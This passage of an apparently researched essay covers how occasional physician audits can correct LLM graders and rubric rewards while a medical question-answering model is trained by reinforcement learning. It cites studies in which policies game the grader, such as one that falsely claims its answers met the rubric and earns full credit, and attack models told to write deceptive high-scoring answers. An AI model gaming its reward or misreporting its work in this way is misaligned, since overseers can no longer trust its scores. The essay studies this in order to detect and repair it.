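estimated pass rate = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the original numbers this is (0.8 + 0.571 − 1) / 0.516, which is again 72 percent. Suppose training raises the true pass rate to 90 percent while the two rates stay the same. The grader will then pass 89.3 percent of the answers. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 81.3 percent, which is almost nine points too low, whereas the formula gives 90 percent.

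This protection makes the estimate less precise. The denominator, the gap used earlier to compare Ren's judges, is only 0.516, so dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. In the original audit, the margin would be about 9 points, compared with 6.2 for the physicians' marks alone, so the developer would have done better to ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is worthwhile. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent even in the most favourable case, when half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

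A developer may also want to measure the gap itself, because it matters for training. The 200 audits give an estimate of 52 points, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. The margin is that wide mainly because only 56 of the answers were bad. An audit of 100 good and 100 bad answers would reduce it to 10.7 points. Nobody knows which answers are bad until the physicians read them, but the developer can get closer to an even split by auditing more of the answers that the grader failed. The developer would then need to correct the estimate for the unequal sampling.

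Reuse is safe only if the grader's two rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows what can happen when they don't. He compared two small models on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a gap of 38 points when it marked Qwen's answers but only 9 when it marked Gemma's. Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates made the error larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

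Separate audits of the two models, combined with a tuned weight, put Gemma ahead by an estimated 14.9 points, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not contain the true value. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a more favourable formula. He also recommends reporting the gap for each model, with its uncertainty, before any corrected score.

Reusing an earlier audit is especially risky when the policy has since been trained against the grader. An audit of the untrained model would have missed the rise in false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found under their weak grader.

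### Rare harms

All these margins concern an average, which a low rate of dangerous answers hardly affects. Suppose physicians read 300 randomly chosen answers and find none that are dangerous. If 1 percent of all answers were dangerous, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So by the usual 95 percent standard, the audit rules out rates above 1 percent but not rates just below it. An assistant that gives a million answers a day could still give nearly 10,000 dangerous ones daily.

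Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean audits. A rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 of them, or 100 hours at two minutes each, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 1,000 hours. The interval from the worked example can't be used here, because if neither the grader nor the physicians find anything wrong in the audited sample, every difference is zero and the formula gives the audit an error of zero.

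A developer can do better by letting the grader choose what the physicians read. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 answers as possibly dangerous. The physicians read 150 flagged answers and 150 others, and find 30 dangerous answers in the first group and none in the second. Dividing 30 by 300 would give a rate of 10 percent, which is far too high, because flagged answers make up half the audit but only 5 percent of the total. Each group has to count according to its true size:

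0.05 × (30 / 150) + 0.95 × (0 / 150) = 0.01

The estimated rate of dangerous answers is 1 percent. The physicians saw 30 dangerous answers, whereas a random sample of 300 would have contained about three, so they have also learned much more about how the policy fails.

The estimate is least certain for the second group, the unflagged answers. Even with no dangerous answers in the sample of 150, the true rate in that group could still be 2 percent, which would add 1.9 points to the total. A single dangerous answer in that sample would have raised the estimate by 0.63 points, the same increase as from 19 dangerous answers in the flagged group. The developer therefore can't spend the whole audit on flagged answers.

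For rare harms, a grader is much more useful for choosing which answers to audit than for adjusting the result. A standard rule, Neyman allocation, divides the audit in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its marks. If 20 percent of flagged answers and 0.1 percent of the others are dangerous, 120 of the 300 audits should go to the flagged group. The resulting estimate has about the same variance as one from 1,300 random labels. If the same flags were used only to correct a random audit, as in prediction-powered inference, the 300 labels would be equivalent to about 360. The factor-of-two limit assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply to the 1,300 figure.

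Even so, the figure of 1,300 is optimistic. With one dangerous answer in 1,000, the 180 audits of unflagged answers would usually find none, and the estimate would be slightly too low. Occasionally they would find one, and the estimate would be much too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observed both errors in models that write code, whose answers could be checked with automatic tests. Weighted estimates mostly matched direct counts down to rates of a few in 100,000, while random sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures. But where the weighted samples covered the failures poorly, some estimates were far below the true count, and a single rare failure pushed others far above it.

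Other methods generate more of the risky answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its answers and use its internal activity to predict which ones are likely to end in the harm. They generate more continuations of those answers, then weight the results to keep the final estimate correct. Because a question may produce a dangerous answer only once in many attempts, one safe answer doesn't show that the question is safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few attempts, and similarities between questions, to decide which questions to try again.

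These methods save expert time only if something indicates where the harm is. A physician who suspects that a policy mishandles methotrexate can direct the audit to questions about it. If the grader doesn't detect a danger and nobody has thought of it, the answers that contain it are in the large unflagged group, and finding them takes about as many audits as random sampling would.

### When the auditing experts disagree

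The formulas assume that the expert's mark is correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either the experts agree or some fixed procedure has settled their differences. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

Random mistakes by experts don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a perfect grader passes 80 percent of answers, and each physician marks 10 percent of good answers as bad and 10 percent of bad answers as good. The physicians will pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. The grader will look six points too lenient, and correcting for that will replace the right figure with a wrong one. Increasing the audit to 10,000 answers would only make the wrong figure more precise. If three physicians marked each answer independently and the majority decided, they would pass 78 percent.

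But if the physicians differ because several views are reasonable, 74 percent may be the figure the developer wants, the rate at which a typical physician would approve of an answer. In that case, spreading the marks over many answers is more efficient. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, one mark on each of 200 answers estimates the approval rate to within 5.8 points, while two marks on each of 100 answers estimate it to within 6.8. A sensible compromise is to collect one physician's mark on most answers and two or three physicians' marks on a random subset, which shows how much they disagree and lets them discuss why.

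Using marks from several raters can also make a judge look better than it is. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared LLM judges with three human raters. The best judge appeared to outperform a human at assessing task quality when the researchers scored it against the raters' average but scored the raters against one another. The advantage disappeared when they used the same comparison for the judge and the raters.

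Some disagreements are about the standard itself, like the one between the Thai bar examiners over a missing section of the code. If half the physicians in an audit would pass 60 percent of answers and the other half 84 percent, the average of 72 percent reflects a standard that none of them holds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when experts can't apply a rubric consistently, a grader that matches one of them may only have learned an unstable convention. It recommends writing the rubric so that two experts can apply it independently, and including examples of the cases on which they first disagreed. Until they can apply it consistently, the developer should report the grader's error under each standard, because more labels can't show which standard is right.

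## Using occasional expert audits to correct the reward during training

If physicians read a sample of the policy's answers during training, the developer can change the reward before any problems get worse. An audit of a finished model can only identify what went wrong.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a policy is learning to answer patients' questions from a rubric reward. After 50 steps, the developer pauses the run, saves a copy of the policy and has it answer 100 questions. Some come from the training set, where an exploit of the grader is likely to show first, and others are new. Physicians read the answers without seeing the grader's scores. They first decide whether they would let a patient receive each answer and note anything wrong with it, then mark which of the rubric's criteria it meets.

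The order matters because a reader who starts from the rubric tends to look for what it lists. Wang and colleagues, who planted flaws in their rewards, validated their reference judge by having two of the researchers regrade answers from 24 points in training with the judge's own rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of check can show that a judge misapplies a rubric, but not that the rubric leaves something out.

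The physicians' two sets of marks help locate the fault. If the physicians and the grader disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, either the grader is making mistakes or the criterion is unclear. If they agree on every criterion but the physicians would still withhold the answer, the rubric is incomplete or the reward combines its criteria badly. *CARE* (2026) similarly distinguishes a flawed rubric, whose criteria contain loopholes, from incomplete coverage.

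The developer then changes the reward and rescores all the answers audited so far, to check that the bad ones now score lower and the good ones don't. If the policy has got worse since the last audit, resuming training from the earlier copy is safer, because a better reward can't reinforce good behaviour that no longer appears in the policy's answers.

The samples used to correct a reward should be separate from those used to test the correction. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) used separate samples when training agents for advertising work. Two experts rated 200 of the agents' runs to calibrate the LLM judges, and experts used a different set of prompts to check whether the trained agents disclosed confidential information. On ordinary prompts, the original agent disclosed it 12.4 percent of the time and the fully trained agent 2.9 percent. However, the experts did this check after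 training, and their findings did not feed back into the reward.

### Why an old audit goes out of date

The physicians' verdicts on the first 100 answers remain valid, but the grader's error rate on those answers may soon be a poor estimate of its error rate on new ones. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts "have your blood checked regularly" as advice to get a clotting test within a few days, and 4 percent of answers contain the phrase at the first audit. GRPO reinforces the phrase whenever it raises an answer's reward above its group's average. If 60 percent of answers contain the phrase by step 200, this error is fifteen times as common as it was at the first audit.

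*PromptOps* (2026) calls a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people "judge drift" and lists changes in users, policies and cases as causes. Reinforcement learning adds another cause, because each step makes the policy more likely to give answers that the grader overrates. When Wang and colleagues trained the policy that learned to claim its answers met the rubric, all eight answers to a question earned full credit in 41.2 percent of groups by step 600, so the rubric score could no longer rank those answers.

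Some graders stay much more accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct, and checked those probabilities against an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for another judge built on the same model, and its error did not grow during training. But a policy probably has fewer ways to earn undeserved reward on questions with an answer key than when it gives open-ended advice.

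A developer can therefore use fresh labels to decide when a grader needs repair. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), at least three people label a new sample every week. The judge passes if its agreement with their majority label is no more than two standard deviations below the labelers' own average. This rule is more lenient when the people disagree more. The judge needs 0.78 if three people score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, but only 0.68 if they score 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. The judge passed every week of a large online trial, but the reviewers kept noticing failures that did not show up in the agreement scores.

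### What an audit can repair

Different faults need different repairs:

| What the physicians find | Repair |
|---|---|
| The grader gives credit too readily in doubtful cases | Raise the cutoff for credit |
| The grader and the physicians read a criterion differently | Reword the criterion |
| An answer has a fault that no criterion covers | Add a criterion |
| A criterion covers the fault, but other points outweigh it | Raise its weight, or change how the criteria combine |
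| Answers are getting worse and no repair to the reward helps | Stop, or return to an earlier copy |

Correcting the grader's average score does nothing for training because GRPO subtracts the average, but changing the grader's cutoff can change which answers earn credit. Suppose the grader gives a probability for each criterion and awards credit above 0.5. If the physicians find that most of the credit awarded between 0.5 and 0.7 is wrong, raising the cutoff to 0.7 removes the undeserved credit in that range, along with a little that was deserved.

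Fitting all the weights to 100 audited answers would be unreliable, and Dawes found that equal weights are hard to beat. It makes more sense to change a single weight that clearly lets a dangerous answer through, such as the weight on the criterion about telling the woman to stop her warfarin. If many easy points together outweigh one serious fault, grouping the criteria may work better.

Neither change helps if the rubric omits the fault. If the physicians see several answers that mention black stools only near the end, the developer can add a criterion that the answer must open by sending the patient to hospital. A stronger grader alone would not have solved this problem, as in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. A model can write some of these additions without an expert. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that adds negative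 rules as it detects new exploits during training.

### Testing repairs to a rubric

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested two ways to repair general rubrics using people's choices between pairs of answers. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of four public collections to develop the rubrics. The first method drops a criterion unless the preferred answer usually scores higher on it. A criterion about length, for example, may give the two answers different scores in many pairs but favour the preferred answer only half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' accuracy at predicting people's choices from 65.0 to 68.6 percent.

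The second method rewrites criteria that are easy to exploit. One model writes answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another checks whether the high-scoring answers do violate it. A third prompt then proposes edits, such as a cap on the score, a clause naming what not to reward, or a rule that good points can't offset a specified fault. The researchers accept an edit only if fewer deceptive answers succeed and agreement among the judges hardly falls. The edits reduced the success rate of deceptive answers from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.531 to 0.519.

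More than a third of the attempts still succeeded, and Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired rubrics. Their attacks came from a model instructed to cheat, so the results don't show how soon a policy in training would find the remaining loopholes.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) changed the reward during training. For each question, their method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from either the starting model or the previous version of the policy. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the human-written rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, which the method adds to the rubric before updating the policy.

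They also prove a bound on the error that an incomplete rubric causes in each update. The bound is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding an important criterion tightens it more than adding a trivial one.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The science column comes from models trained on 1,864 questions with experts' rubrics, and the other columns from models trained on 1,500 general questions. AlpacaEval is a general benchmark in which a judge compares answers.

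| Reward | Science rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | Wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| People's fixed rubrics | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from the starting model's answers alone | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 41.4 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

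New criteria scored higher than the fixed rubrics in every column. But on the science questions, criteria drawn from the starting model's answers account for 1.7 of the 2.3 points gained. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading a model's answers before finishing the rubric, rather than from updating the rubric as the policy changes. The comparisons mattered more on AlpacaEval, though adjusting for length shrinks their advantage.

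No expert read answers during these runs. The instructions also required o3-mini to base each new criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If neither answer recognises black stools as an emergency, the comparison won't produce a criterion about it, though a physician reading the same pair could supply one.

### What physicians found in an outcome-based reward

In *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), four physicians examined a trained medical model and the rubrics used to train it. The rewards come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The program cuts each patient's record at a random point. A language model that has access to what happened afterwards writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric, while the model being trained gets only the earlier part. The rubric can therefore reward a dose change that the patient's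 doctors made the next day. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later record would more often reflect good care.

Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians annotated 230 cases from 101 patients, making 2,496 judgments about individual criteria. They considered 89.1 percent of the criteria relevant, reworded 1.5 percent and added 1.2 percent. But they kept only 27 of the 71 criteria that penalised unsafe behaviour. One surgeon wrote all 30 additions, eight of which called for examining the patient first. The model's answers already met 25 of the 30, so most of them would probably have changed its reward very little.

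The grader was a larger problem. It agreed with the physicians on 76.7 percent of criteria, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.70 between physicians. Nagar and colleagues tried to correct it by adding five examples of the physicians' judgments to its instructions, but agreement stayed at 76.7 percent. For a second grader, MedGemma, agreement rose from 77.3 to 77.7 percent, but kappa fell from 0.42 to 0.40. They decided not to retrain the graders because about 100 cases from each pair of physicians seemed too few.

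The physicians' comments were more useful for finding missing criteria. In 14 cases the model described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack, although the patients included women in their seventies. It also recommended new drugs without mentioning those the patient was already taking. Nagar and colleagues propose adding criteria on drug interactions and age, and a reward for staying faithful to the record. They used the physicians' work to adjust prompts, evaluate judges and compare models, but did not retrain the policy, so the effect of these changes on its answers is unknown.

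A correction can also do harm when a program applies it too widely. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, built a system that answers questions about 159 cancer trial records and turns corrections into short, reusable programs. The researchers simulated feedback on 299 questions by supplying the reference answers, and no clinician took part.

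Accuracy on 1,201 other questions, measured by F1, rose from 77.9 to 84.9 percent. On questions about dosing schedules, it rose from 21.0 to 93.1 percent. But on 17 questions about one class of cancer drugs, accuracy fell from 100 to 5.9 percent because the system applied a rule it had learned for a related kind of question. The experiment changed stored rules rather than a reward, but a new rubric criterion could be misapplied in the same way. This is a good reason to rescore previously correct answers before training resumes.

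### Choosing which answers experts read

An automated grader can pass cases to another grader when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for doing this with a guarantee. A judge compares two answers several times, each time with different examples of people's preferences in its instructions, and its confidence is high when the results agree. If its confidence is below a cutoff, a stronger model takes over. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

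The method sets the cutoff using about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. Suppose the developer wants the system to agree with people at least 85 percent of the time. At some cutoff, the judge is confident about 300 of the 500 comparisons and disagrees with people on 33 of those, or 11 percent. Allowing for chance, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be almost 14 percent. That is still below the 15 percent limit, so the method can try a lower cutoff, and it stops before this upper estimate exceeds 15 percent.

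On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the system reached the 85 percent target in 91 percent of random trials and gave a verdict on 63.2 percent of comparisons. People also tended to disagree more on the comparisons it left undecided. The guarantee assumes that the new answers resemble those used to set the cutoff. Jung and colleagues found that it still held when the answers came from different models, but those models had not been trained against the judge.

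In training, the most damaging errors may be ones the grader makes confidently. The policy that claimed to have met its rubric got full marks for derivations it had left out. A developer who sends physicians only the cases where the grader is uncertain might never see such an answer, so each audit still has to include some randomly chosen cases.

### What the audits would cost

If experts audit 100 answers every 50 steps of a 300-step run, they review 600 answers over six audits. At five minutes an answer and $150 an hour, this takes 50 hours and costs $7,500. The last audit, which accounts for $1,250 of that, comes too late to change the run and serves only as a final check.

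The table compares this with heavier use of physicians. It assumes 512 answers per step (as in the DeepSeek-R1 run), for a total of 153,600. The third row assumes the grader is unsure as often as Jung and colleagues' system was.

| Physicians read | Readings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers every 50 steps | 600 | 50 | $7,500 |
| The same, with a second physician on 20 of each 100 | 720 | 60 | $9,000 |
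| Every answer the grader is unsure about (36.8%) | 56,500 | 4,710 | $707,000 |
| Every answer | 153,600 | 12,800 | $1,920,000 |

Full labelling costs 256 times as much as the basic audit. It would also slow the run, because each step would need almost 43 hours of reading before the policy could learn from it. Five physicians could finish an audit of 100 answers in under two hours. These figures leave out the time needed to design and test each repair.

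A sample of 100 answers estimates the pass rate only to within about nine percentage points, and more than a third of such samples would miss a fault present in 1 percent of answers. A sample this size is mainly useful for finding common faults that a physician can describe.

### How audits can fail

If the physicians and the grader make the same mistake, an audit will find no disagreement and the reward will stay wrong. Both might follow an outdated guideline or overlook the same omission. In the study of AI-drafted messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. If 12 of 100 answers contained errors like those, an audit might find three or four. Adding ten answers with known errors to each audit would cost about $125 and show how many the physicians miss. Patients' later outcomes can expose some of the shared mistakes, which is an advantage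 of rubrics like those in *CLR-voyance*.

Physicians can also reward fluent or exhaustive text. When Nagar and colleagues had the four physicians compare models' answers without knowing their source, the surgeons chose the longer answer in 88.9 percent of their decisive verdicts and the family physicians in 64.3 percent. The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, or around five minutes of reading, but the surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18.5 seconds. Verdicts made this quickly are a weak basis for changing a reward, although the recorded times may exclude some reading and the longer answers may have been better.

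The two groups also wanted different things. One surgeon valued long lists of possibilities because "missing something is medical negligence". A family physician wanted the answer first and fewer tests, and wrote most of the comments about invented facts. An audit by the surgeons alone might have added more criteria for completeness, while one by the family physicians might have penalised the extra material those criteria reward. A developer has to decide who the model is for before turning either view into a reward.

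Seeing the machine's work can also influence experts. The family physicians saw AI-written criteria and a reference answer, and they did not reword or add any criteria. The rubrics may have suited their cases, or the physicians may have found it easier to accept a plausible list than to write a better one. Hiding the grader's verdict removes only one source of influence, so physicians should record the faults they see before reading any machine-written material.

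Damage can also occur between audits. In one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, about three fifths of the loss in appropriateness would have occurred before an audit at step 50. Six audits at steps 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 300 would cost the same as six evenly spaced ones and detect such a decline earlier.

Between audits, a stronger judge than the one used for training can score the policy's outputs, as in the rubric dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their scores, so a growing gap is a reason to hold the next audit sooner. If both judges share a blind spot, only the scheduled audits can catch it.

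### No expert labels, a few, or all of them

None of these studies compares no audits, occasional audits and full expert feedback in otherwise identical reinforcement learning runs. The closest is *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which varied how many of a model's preference labels came from people. GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers in two public datasets. A reward model trained on those labels then helped find the pairs GPT-4o had probably mislabelled, and human labels replaced GPT-4o's on some of them. The reward model then trained again on a cleaner set, and the cycle repeated.

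The researchers used the resulting labels to train Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model to one trained only to imitate good answers.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a chosen 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

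A few well-chosen labels worked at least as well as a full set, and better than the same number of random ones. This depended on giving human labels extra weight and leaving out doubtful machine labels. In a related experiment on the conversations, accuracy at predicting preferences was 87.7 percent with these two measures and 75.8 percent without them. A handful of audited answers could likewise have little effect if a developer simply mixed them into a large set of automated grades.

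The comparison favours sparse feedback less than it first appears to. Six percent of the conversations is nearly 10,000 labels, which would cost about $120,000 at the rates above. The labels came from existing collections, not from domain experts. The researchers had also first reversed 20 to 25 percent of them using a reward model trained on the full set, so the sparse labels contained information from all the others. With the original labels, the model trained on people's judgments alone won 51.0 percent of the time on conversations and 59.4 percent on summaries, hardly better than the model trained on GPT-4o's judgments.

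Xu and colleagues also trained the final models on a fixed set of answers, so no policy could learn to exploit the grader between rounds of labelling. Testing whether a policy would do so requires new answers at every step. If physicians read every answer in a small run of 100 steps with 64 answers each, the 6,400 readings would cost about $80,000. A cheaper first test could use exam questions and replace the expert with the answer key. One policy would train on an LLM judge's scores alone, another would train on scores from a judge corrected against the key on 100 answers at each audit, and a third would train on the key throughout. This would show whether occasional corrections can keep up with a changing policy, but not how well physicians would make them.
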